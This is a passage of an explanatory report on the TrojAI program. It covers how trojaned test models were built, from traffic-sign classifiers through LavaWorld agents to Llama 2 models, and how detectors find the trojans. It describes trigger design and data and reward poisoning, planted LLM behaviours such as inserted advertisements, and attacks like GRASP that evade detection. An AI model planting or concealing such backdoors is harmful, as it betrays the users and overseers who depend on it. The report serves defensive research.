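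ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common trojans are, but the chance that an alarm is correct does. If half the models have trojans, as in TrojAI's collection overall, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would be right in nine out of ten alarms. If only 2% have trojans, a mix that the Army Research Office proposed for later stages, about five out of six alarms would be false. The share among models in actual use may be lower still. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, though the detectors could have missed one.

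### What else looks like a trojan

A classifier that keeps mistaking one traffic sign for another may just be badly trained, but a detector can flag it as having a trojan. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major problem throughout the program. The testers tried to reduce them by using only models with high accuracy. They also released the 28,235 models they hadn't used, which is more than they put into the rounds. According to the Department of Commerce's catalog entry for this collection, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were spares and others fell short on accuracy or on how reliably the trojan worked.

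Adversarial examples are harder to rule out. A detector may find an adversarial patch that fools a clean model, and the patch behaves much like a trigger even though nobody deliberately trained the weakness into the model. The testers therefore used published defenses to make their models more resistant.

The Army Research Office also defined the first triggers narrowly. Each was a polygon of one color that covered 2% to 25% of the object's surface, had to work from different angles and in different light, and made the model assign every kind of object to the same wrong class. Few accidental weaknesses have all these properties, but performers still had to add filters to their detectors to remove false alarms.

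For scoring, an alarm on a clean model has to count as an error, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a detector finds planted trojans. A buyer might not consider that alarm an error, since a self-driving car that ignores stop signs because of a sticker is dangerous whether or not someone planned it. The program later studied these unplanned weaknesses, called natural trojans, separately.

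The way the testers made the models could also affect the result. Models trained from scratch began with different random weights and ended up quite different from one another. When the testers planted trojans by retraining one public model, the weights stayed close to the original, so methods that compare weights could detect trojans much more easily by looking for odd changes. The testers therefore preferred to train from scratch, but they couldn't afford to do so for large language models.

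### The costs of hidden tests

IARPA wanted software that a buyer could run without help from the researchers who built it. NIST enforced this by running the detectors itself on hidden test models, which also gave every team the same hardware and time limit. If NIST had sent the models to the teams, the researchers could have fixed crashes, adjusted settings for individual models or even studied suspicious outputs themselves, and a good score might have reflected their skill more than the quality of the software.

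It also took a lot of engineering. Research code usually runs with its author nearby to fix problems, but here it had to run unattended on someone else's machine. A team whose container failed to start had to rebuild it, upload it and wait for the server's next check, then wait again for the error report. NIST later required detectors to expose their settings and to be able to retrain themselves on new sets of models, which meant more work for the teams but made the detectors more useful to others.

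The same process produced the public and the hidden test models, so a detector could do well by learning the patterns of that process. Hiding the test models couldn't make them more like the ones a real attacker would build. The Army Research Office also told performers not to develop new attacks, including ones meant to evade detection, although the testers could use any that others published. This rule has the same weakness as the one in GARD, since a real attacker can adapt a trojan to the published detectors. NIST's *Results* warns that each leaderboard score applies only to its own dataset and doesn't indicate how good a detector is in general.

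## How did the TrojAI rounds move from image classifiers to language models?

TrojAI's testers built 27 sets of models between 2020 and 2024. The first contained image classifiers that recognized made-up traffic signs, and some of the last contained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The triggers also became harder to find and often more realistic. Each TrojAI score applies to one set, so its meaning depends on what that set contains. Because of limited resources, the testers included far fewer large models, so there is much less evidence about how well detectors work on them.

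### Traffic signs

For the first round, in June 2020, the testers pasted synthetic traffic signs onto road scenes. Each model learned to recognize five of 600 possible signs, and was right more than 99% of the time despite rain, fog and awkward viewing angles. In half the models, a single-color polygon on the sign caused a wrong answer.

According to the design notes in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the testers varied the model's architecture, the size of the trigger polygon and the share of training pictures they poisoned. None of the three had a clear effect on how well detectors did, although one might expect larger polygons to be easier to find. Because of a software bug, six models were also labeled as trojaned when they had no trigger. Two of them were in the 100-model test set, so a detector that correctly called them clean lost points.

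According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the models in the August 2020 round recognized between 5 and 25 signs and used more than 20 architectures instead of three. A trigger could now affect one class of sign, two classes or all of them.

A trigger that works on only one class is harder to find. It might make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on other signs. To train a model to behave this way, the testers also put the trigger patch on other signs in the training data and left their labels correct. For a model with 25 classes, a detector has to search 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of true and wrong classes, compared with 25 possible wrong answers when the trigger works on every class.

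The August round also introduced triggers that altered the entire image, such as a sepia tone. The testers called these triggers Instagram filters. Many detectors searched for a small patch that changed the model's answer, but the filters don't use a patch.

The third round opened in October 2020, earlier than it otherwise would have. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) attributes the timing to the teams' progress and to concerns about false positives in the second round's data. The new models had the same design as the second round's, but the testers added adversarial training by two methods so that detectors would find fewer accidental weaknesses in clean models.

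In the fourth round, which opened that December, a model could have several triggers, and a trigger could be conditional. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that worked only in one place, such as the bottom left of the sign, and others that worked only in one color. A model might put a sign in one wrong class if it had a red polygon on it and in a different wrong class if the polygon was blue. The program never put more than four triggers in a model, because each additional one made accidental errors more likely.

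### Text

In February 2021 the testers moved to sentiment classification, where a model classifies a text as positive or negative. Detectors could no longer use an important method for images, which was to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then improve a suspected trigger little by little. Text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

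The triggers were single words or short phrases. Some were meaningless combinations, which are unlikely to set off the trojan by accident but may catch a reader's eye. Others were common idioms, which attract no attention, but an innocent user may type one and set off the trojan. The testers didn't try a textual equivalent of the Instagram filter, which might have been a change to the style of a whole passage.

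The next round used the same task with a larger pool of architectures, but the testers published only 48 training models, down from 1,656. The test set shrank only slightly, from 504 models to 480. Reese and colleagues explain that the program cut its training sets to encourage detectors that would work more generally and to imitate a buyer who has few examples. The smaller training set made the task harder without making the scores much less reliable.

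TrojAI added two more language tasks in 2021: named entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people, places and organizations in a text, and extractive question answering, in which it picks out the passage that answers a question. An attacker has many more wrong answers to choose from in question answering than in sentiment classification, because the model can select almost any stretch of text instead of one of a few labels. According to TrojAI's *Round9 is Live on the Leaderboard* (2022), the January 2022 round combined all three tasks.

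### Objects that disappear

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it recognizes in a picture. The testers used such models in 2022 and 2023, with triggers that could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example from Reese and colleagues, a patch on a zebra makes the model miss that zebra but still find the others. Other triggers affected every object of a class, even when the trigger was in the background. In a picture of a real street, the testers placed a trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

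The TrojAI rounds returned to image classification in September 2022, between the two object detection rounds. Majurski (2022) wrote in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard* that the aim was to capture the teams' progress since the fourth round.

The 2023 round also tested whether a trojan is easier to hide in a model that is larger than its task requires. Reese and colleagues argue that a network needing all its capacity for its main task has little room for a trojan, so the trojan leaves more visible traces in the weights. In an oversized network, the trojan can be spread over weights that the main task hardly uses. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, announced that the new models would have more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

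### Malware and network traffic

From December 2022 the testers also planted trojans in models that detect malicious software. The first of these models classified PDF files using 135 numbers that described each file, such as the page count and the number of JavaScript objects. The testers chose between 3 and 30 of the numbers that mattered most to a clean model, set them to particular values in some harmless files, and trained a new model on data that included those files. The new model learned to treat this combination of values as a sign that a file was harmless, so an attacker could get malware past it by giving a malicious file the same values.

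The testers altered only harmless files and left their labels unchanged, so someone checking the training data for wrong labels would find nothing. They also made only changes that kept each PDF valid. When they planted trojans in models for Android apps in 2023, they altered only the permissions and hardware listed in an app's manifest, which an attacker can easily edit. They wanted a difficult round, so they first tried existing detectors on these models. The best detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

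Two rounds in early 2024 used models that detected botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in internet traffic. Each model treated the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 grayscale image. Those bytes include the addresses of the connected machines, so a model could learn to recognize the addresses in the training data rather than the malicious traffic. The testers randomized the addresses and ran the round again a month later.

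### Agents that seek out lava

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, and it learns from the rewards for its actions. Because the agent has no fixed set of training data to poison, the testers planted trojans by changing the reward.

In LavaWorld, the first of these rounds (2023), an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square. A line of lava with one safe gap lies in the way, and the agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal after t steps, it earns

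R = 1 − 0.9 × t / T

where T is the largest number of steps allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 earns 0.82 and one that arrives after 80 earns 0.28. Stepping into lava ends the attempt and earns nothing.

For part of the training, the testers multiplied all the numbers that describe the agent's view by one constant and added another. This change was the trigger. While it was present, the agent earned a reward for reaching lava, which shrank with time, and nothing for reaching the goal. The agent learned to head for the goal when its view was normal and for the lava when it was altered. The testers had to find a suitable mix of normal and poisoned training for each trojan.

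This trigger is not very realistic, because an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, distinguish such simple triggers from *in-distribution* ones, which can occur in the agent's normal surroundings. The testers used this idea in Randomized LavaWorld, where lava squares are placed at random. The trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, a rare pattern that could arise by chance. Once the agent had seen the cross, only the lava squares in it earned a reward for the rest of the attempt. In a comparable real setting, an attacker would only need to arrange objects where the agent could see them.

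Two rounds in 2024 extended the idea. In Colorful Memory, the trigger was a pattern of wall colors that the agent had to remember, because it could no longer see the pattern when it had to choose between two corridors. The other round used a simulated vehicle that normally drove to a target and avoided an obstacle. If other moving objects flanked or followed the vehicle in a particular way, it drove at the obstacle instead.

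### Language models

TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, because both planting and detecting a trojan require access to the model's weights. The first round for these models opened in April 2024. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, all the models came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The testers retrained half of them in full and the other half with LoRA, a method that needs less computation and trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

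Training from scratch was too expensive, so TrojAI adapted public models. This also matched a realistic threat, in which someone downloads a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, adds a trojan and uploads the result under a similar name.

Reese and colleagues list 12 training models and 12 test models for the round. NIST also lists 12 test models but only two training models, both trojaned, and it referred teams to Hugging Face for clean examples. Either way, teams had very few examples of trojaned language models to learn from.

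The trojan made the model give a particular reply when the prompt contained a particular phrase. This was a poor way to hide the trojan, since the model could reveal the phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model added "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen this sequence many times while the testers were planting the trojan and rarely before. A language model learns to predict the next token, so training it to respond to the trigger also trained it to generate the trigger. An image classifier outputs only a label, so it can't reveal a trigger patch this way.

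A detector could therefore try likely first words and look for continuations to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability. This reduced the search from whole phrases to single words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences but only 32,000 first tokens. A good score in this round could thus reflect how the testers had planted the trojan, and might not carry over to trojans planted by an attacker who avoided the mistake.

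For the October 2024 round, the testers changed how models responded to the trigger. They used a Llama model to write altered answers to a large set of questions, then trained models on both the normal and the altered answers. In one version, the trigger made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise a related fictional product, such as a pan if the question was about cooking. The models also invented advertisements that weren't in their training data, so they had learned a general behavior rather than a list of fixed replies.

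This removed one of the clues from April, since a detector could no longer look for one fixed reply. Checking the answers for accuracy wouldn't have helped much either, because the part before the advertisement was right. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase. Grimes and colleagues, whose work Reese and colleagues describe, made trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. Success in the October round would be little evidence that a detector could find this kind of trojan, because recovering one exact phrase wouldn't reveal it.

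### Rounds for removing trojans

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 partly to study *mitigation*, which means removing or weakening a trojan while keeping the model useful. The testers held a mitigation round for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models that October.

In such a round, a team's program receives a model without being told whether it has a trojan, and perhaps a few sample inputs. It returns a repaired model, which may include a filter that screens or cleans inputs. The testers then run the repaired model on normal inputs and on inputs with the trigger. The main score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of normal ability that the model kept:

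Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan behavior appears. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If a repair lowers the ASR from 90% to 30% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, it cuts the ASR by two thirds and keeps nine tenths of the MMLU score, so the fidelity is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

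A repair that changes nothing scores 0, but one that ruins the model could still score fairly well. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If the model originally scored 60% and the repair destroyed the trojan along with most of the model's abilities, the fidelity would be 25 / 60, or about 0.42. A buyer would therefore need to look at the two parts of the score separately, and the leaderboard shows both. It also shows how much ability clean models kept, which matters because repairing a model that had no trojan can only harm it.

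### Fewer and larger models

The table gives the sizes of all 27 datasets as Reese and colleagues report them. The dates come from the dataset names, but several rounds opened some weeks earlier.

| Dataset | Task | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 1,392 |
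| December 2020 | Image classification | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 1,584 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 1,583 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 2,664 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 | 1,008 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 384 | 960 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 | 840 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 210 | 420 | 420 | 1,050 |
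| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 144 | 432 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 216 | 720 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 180 | 486 |
| July 2023 | LavaWorld | 238 | 238 | 238 | 714 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | none | 360 |
| August 2023 | Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 296 | 814 |
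| November 2023 | Android malware | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| March 2024 | Network traffic | 384 | 48 | 48 | 480 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | none | 24 |
| June 2024 | Image classification, mitigation | 287 | 24 | none | 311 |
| August 2024 | Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 462 | 1,044 |
| September 2024 | Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
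| October 2024 | Simulated vehicle | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | none | 147 |
| October 2024 | Large language models, mitigation | 2 | 21 | none | 23 |
| December 2024 | Cyber security ("git" dataset) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| **All** | | | | | **19,264** |

The three sets of large language models contain 194 models, which make up 1% of the total but take up a quarter of the storage. Late in the program, the testers could still build large sets of small models, as they did with Windows malware in August 2024. For language models, the testers had to choose between larger models and more of them because of the computing required.

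A small test set makes a score much less certain. A detector that judged all 12 test models correctly in April 2024 could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as 74% on models of that kind, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The same perfect result on the 504 test models of March 2021 would raise that lower end above 99%. Mistakes in preparing the models also matter more in a small set. Two wrong labels among 100 models, as in the first round, are a minor problem, but two among 12 could change which team wins.

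The October 2024 detection round measured accuracy considerably more precisely. With 136 test models, the measured accuracy of a detector that was right 90% of the time would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But none of the language model rounds had a holdout set to reveal overfitting.

The April 2024 test models all came from Llama 2, so adding more would have shown only how well detectors work on trojans planted in Llama 2 by the same few methods. The early image rounds covered more than 20 architectures, so there is much more reason to expect their results to hold for another small image classifier than to expect the Llama 2 results to hold for another language model.

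## How can a trojan be found in a trained model?

TrojAI's researchers settled on two ways to look for a trojan. In *weight analysis*, a detector looks for traces of the trojan in the model's weights without running the model. In *trigger inversion*, the detector searches for an input pattern that works as a trigger. Ordinary security software can't replace either method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malware scanner may find malicious code in a model file, but a poisoned model need not contain any.

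### Measuring the weights

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built a detector that analyzes a model's weights directly. It computes statistics for every layer and joins them into one list of numbers. The developers first compute these lists for models they know to be clean or trojaned, then use them to train a classifier, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). To test a new model, the detector computes its list, and the classifier returns the probability that the model contains a trojan.

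Some of the statistics are simple, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, or the norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. Others describe what a layer does to its input. A layer's weights form a matrix that stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the *singular values* are those amounts. Reese and colleagues, who loosely call them eigenvalues, also list the *stable rank*, which is roughly the number of directions that matter:

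stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ_max²

Here the σ's are the singular values and σ_max is the largest. A hypothetical layer with four singular values of 2 has a stable rank of 16 / 4 = 4. If planting a trojan raised one of them to 6, the stable rank would drop to 48 / 36, or about 1.3, even if the average weight barely changed.

A detector can compute these numbers for a whole layer or for each of its channels, such as the color channels of an image. Computing them for each channel can reveal a change that the layer's average hides, but it produces more numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

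### Neurons in any order

Summary statistics discard most of the detail in a model's weights. Comparing models weight by weight would keep that detail, but the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons. The first neuron multiplies the input by 3, and the output layer multiplies the result by 2. For the second neuron, these weights are 1 and 5. An input of 1 gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, moves every weight to a different position but leaves the output at 11.

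The neurons in a ten-neuron layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same ordering, and an attacker could shuffle the neurons on purpose.

Averages and singular values are the same in any order, so ICSI's method avoids the problem. SRI International wanted to learn better statistics from the weights themselves, using a classifier whose answer can't depend on the order. For three numbers, a general formula with terms up to squares and products has 13 coefficients. If every order has to give the same result, only four remain:

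y = a + b Σx + c Σx² + d (Σx)²

Four are enough for any number of inputs, so the classifier has much less to learn. SRI's researchers worked out similar sums for matrices whose rows and columns can both change order, and stacked them into a neural network. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has, so the team used raw weights only for the small PDF malware classifiers. For those classifiers, raw weights worked better than the histograms of weights and singular values that SRI used in other rounds.

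In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), Huster, Lin and colleagues used a simpler classifier and aligned the models before comparing them. In the version that Reese and colleagues describe, the detector sorts each block of weights by size. Both orderings of the two-neuron network then become the lists (1, 3) and (2, 5), and the detector can compare, for example, the 500th-smallest weight in one model with the 500th-smallest in another. Sorting also loses information. A network that pairs the input weight 1 with the output weight 2, and 3 with 5, has the same sorted lists but gives 17 instead of 11.

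### Why a linear classifier can be enough

After sorting, the detector uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + b))

The t's are the model's weights, p is the estimated probability of a trojan, and the classifier learns the coefficients c and b from known models.

A linear classifier can detect a trojan from small shifts in many of a model's weights because their effects add up, just as tiny changes to many pixels can together fool an image classifier. Suppose a trojan shifts each of 1,000 weights by a tenth of that weight's standard deviation across models. If the classifier's coefficients are equal in size and have the right signs, the shifts add up to 100 times the standard deviation of one weight, while independent random variation comes to only about 32 times. The average scores of clean and trojaned models are then about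 three standard deviations apart.

A linear classifier can easily overfit when there are far more weights than example models. It can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The developers therefore keep only the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and within those the 1,000 weights that individually best distinguish trojaned from clean models. This reduces overfitting, but the selection can also pick up coincidences. Among a million useless weights tested on 210 models, the best would reach a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.7 by chance, so the developers can only tell whether the detector works by testing it on new models.

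When all the models come from one public model, the detector can subtract that model's weights to leave only the changes. The models' neurons are usually still in their original order, so sorting them does more harm than good. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of street-scene classifier in TrojAI.

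### Without models to compare

A buyer may have no collection of clean and trojaned models to compare against. One kind of trojan may still be detectable from the last layer of an image classifier alone. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test for this kind of trojan that needs neither data nor reference models, and a team at the University of California San Diego used this approach in TrojAI.

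The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and it multiplies each row by the features that the earlier layers have extracted. In most common architectures these features can't be negative. If a trigger has to turn pictures of every class into the attacker's target class, that class must win for a much wider range of features than the others do. Training achieves this by giving its row more positive weight, so the row's sum stands out. Dixon's Q-test measures how much:

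Q = gap between the largest sum and the next / range of all the sums

If the sums were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.6, Q would be 1.3 / 1.6, or 0.81. For five values from a bell curve, a Q above 0.71 is unlikely to occur by chance, so the last class is suspicious. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trigger that affects only stop signs, because the target class then has to accept only a few additional features. The sums also vary naturally between architectures, so even this test is more reliable when reference models are available to set the threshold.

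*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another method that needs no reference models. The detector runs the suspect model on a few clean images and counts how often each class appears among its raw predictions, before the model discards duplicate boxes. It then compares these counts with the class frequencies in the training data, so it needs information that TrojAI's hypothetical buyer wouldn't have.

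### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion produces something the buyer can test. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, predates TrojAI's first round. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that class:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

minimize over m and p: average of L(x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean picture and p is a pattern of the same size. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the picture there. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss L is small when the model assigns the altered picture x′ to class t. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch, and λ sets the weight given to that size.

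The detector improves m and p in small steps, up to 300 per class in the implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

A clean model usually needs a large patch, because the patch has to overwhelm whatever is in the picture. A trojan is a shortcut that a small patch can activate. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the masks it finds, using an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

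MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the masks for five classes cover 80, 90, 100, 110 and 15 pixels. The median is 90. The distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 75, so the MAD is 10, or 14.8 when multiplied by the constant. The 15-pixel mask has an index of 75 / 14.8, or about 5, and the 110-pixel mask about 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class with an unusually small mask if the index is above 2, according to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

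*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this amounts to a search for the smallest adversarial patch. It works only if such patches are large in clean models and triggers are small, which isn't always true. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search on a CIFAR-10 model produced a "trigger" that looked like an airplane and made the model answer "airplane", which is little evidence of a trojan. An attacker can also plant triggers for many classes at once. Their masks are then all small, so none is an outlier and the comparison fails.

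### How TrojAI's teams improved the search

An attacker's sticker is usually in one piece, but unrestricted optimization often produces a patch made of many specks scattered over the picture. SRI's TopoTrigger therefore penalizes separate pieces. It measures how distinct each piece is using persistent homology, a branch of topology. The optimizer couldn't use a plain count of the pieces, because the count doesn't change when a mask value changes slightly.

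As a threshold on the mask's values falls, each peak appears as a separate region and later joins a larger one. A region that appears at 0.7 and joins its neighbor at 0.2 has a persistence of 0.5. The optimizer can gradually reduce this number until the region fades away or merges with the main one.

TopoTrigger also runs the search several times, penalizing triggers similar to those already found. A separate classifier then assesses the candidates by their shape, color, number of pieces and effect on the model's answers. This classifier must be trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, so the method loses one of inversion's advantages.

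Running a full Neural Cleanse search for every class, or every pair of classes, is slow. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed a faster method, K-Arm, which works briefly on one candidate class or pair and then chooses which to work on next. It favors candidates whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, but chooses partly at random so that it can return to those whose patches shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, for example, the true target's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another well-known method.

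The same group's Ex-Ray filters out false alarms. Two traffic signs might differ only in a red border, so a red patch could make even a clean model mistake one for the other. Ex-Ray finds the neurons that account for the normal difference between two classes by swapping their activity between pictures of each class until the model's answers swap too. If a suspected trigger acts largely through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class, though such a trigger would also be less secret.

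A mask and pattern can't easily represent a trigger such as a photo filter, which changes the entire picture. FeatureRE therefore also looks for the trigger's effect inside the network, where the researchers found that trojan features occupy a distinct region. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the picture along with the mask and pattern.

All these searches rely on gradients. A team at Indiana University Bloomington found that trojaned models typically also respond to approximate versions of the trigger, so the optimizer's score improves as it gets close. The team then designed an attack, GRASP, that makes the response to the trigger more abrupt. It evaded gradient-based inversion without weakening the trojan.

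For reinforcement learning agents, SRI built a detector that doesn't need to search for the trigger. It measures how slight changes in what the agent sees would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In LavaWorld, for example, a trojaned agent may not react negatively to lava as a clean agent does, even when no trigger is in view. A classifier trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned can detect this difference.

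### Words can't change by small amounts

PICCOLO, Purdue's method for text, inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and represents it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The model receives a mixture of words weighted by these probabilities. Unlike words, probabilities can change gradually, so an optimizer can raise the probabilities of words that push the model toward the wrong answer.

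PICCOLO produces a ranking of likely trigger words, which often don't work as a trigger by themselves. It then checks whether the model's final decision depends unusually strongly on the presence of one of these words, and if so, it reports a trojan without trying to recover the exact phrase.

A mixture can also score well without being close to any real word. DBS, another Purdue method, deals with this by means of a *temperature* τ, which controls how evenly the probability is spread:

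probability of word i = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(zⱼ/τ)

The z's are adjustable scores. For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the leading word a probability of 67%, and a temperature of 0.2 gives it 99%. DBS begins with broad mixtures of words and gradually lowers the temperature, which forces the search to settle on real words. Starting at a low temperature would fix the choice too early, often on a wrong word.

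### Looking for the answer instead

This approach fails for language models that write free text. A detector can try both possible answers of a sentiment classifier, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token responses. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to optimize the trigger and the response together. On a test model, four optimization methods got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and response had a loss of 0.1.

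BAIT, which Purdue's team used in TrojAI, searches for the response the attacker planted rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, including those of its own response. Poisoned training repeats the attacker's response many times, so the model also learns to continue it from its opening words. If a detector supplies the first token of that response after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

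Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for the average probability of the next correct token:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the response, t is the position in it, and V is the vocabulary size. α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the full correct response on poisoned and clean examples, respectively. The derivation assumes that the attacker's trigger and response never occur in clean data, so the opening of the response is much more likely to come from a poisoned example than from a clean one, even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 throughout the response. Real models can fall below the bound where the assumptions don't quite hold.

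BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word. It appends the token to about 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token across them, adds the most likely one, and repeats. The average probability along the resulting sentence is its Q-score. An ordinary opening such as "The" leads to different continuations for different prompts, which gives a low score. In the TrojAI work, BAIT reported a trojan if the highest score exceeded 0.9.

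Averaging over twenty prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability. In one poisoned model, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the estimated probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". Always choosing the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT looks one step further ahead for each of them before choosing. When the probabilities are spread too widely, it abandons that opening, which saves time.

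BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also test some models whose weights are secret. But it mainly targets trojans with one fixed response. It has no single sentence to reconstruct if a model advertises a different invented product for each question, as models in TrojAI's October 2024 round did.

SRI's method for language models instead looks for memorized sequences. It assigns a score to a beginning x and a continuation y:

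score = P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The logarithm is large when the beginning makes an otherwise unlikely continuation much more likely. With invented figures, if "laboratory thermometer" had a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" but 0.00000001 in general, the logarithm would be about 18. For "York" after "New", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0005, it would be about 6. The detector flags a model if its sequences score suspiciously high. This method suits TrojAI's April 2024 models, which had memorized their triggers.

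### Newer methods for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that also exploits memorization. It gives the suspect model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. Models often respond by reproducing examples from their latest training, including poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, then collects text that recurs in the outputs, since it is likely to include the trigger.

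It then places each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and computes a loss:

loss = average over questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. This tends to be low for a trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which falls if the trigger calls for a particular response. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which drops when the trigger changes the answer. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

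The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. The search also requires no assumptions about the hidden behavior, but the final test does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure computer code, and a different kind of trojan might need a new one. They tested their own poisoned models and models that others had poisoned by fine-tuning, and detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers or use triggers that depend on context.

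Researchers have also revived weight analysis for language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes in clean fine-tuned models. At first it flagged two clean models, apparently because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling all the changes to a typical size removed these false alarms. For one of the three model families, though, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

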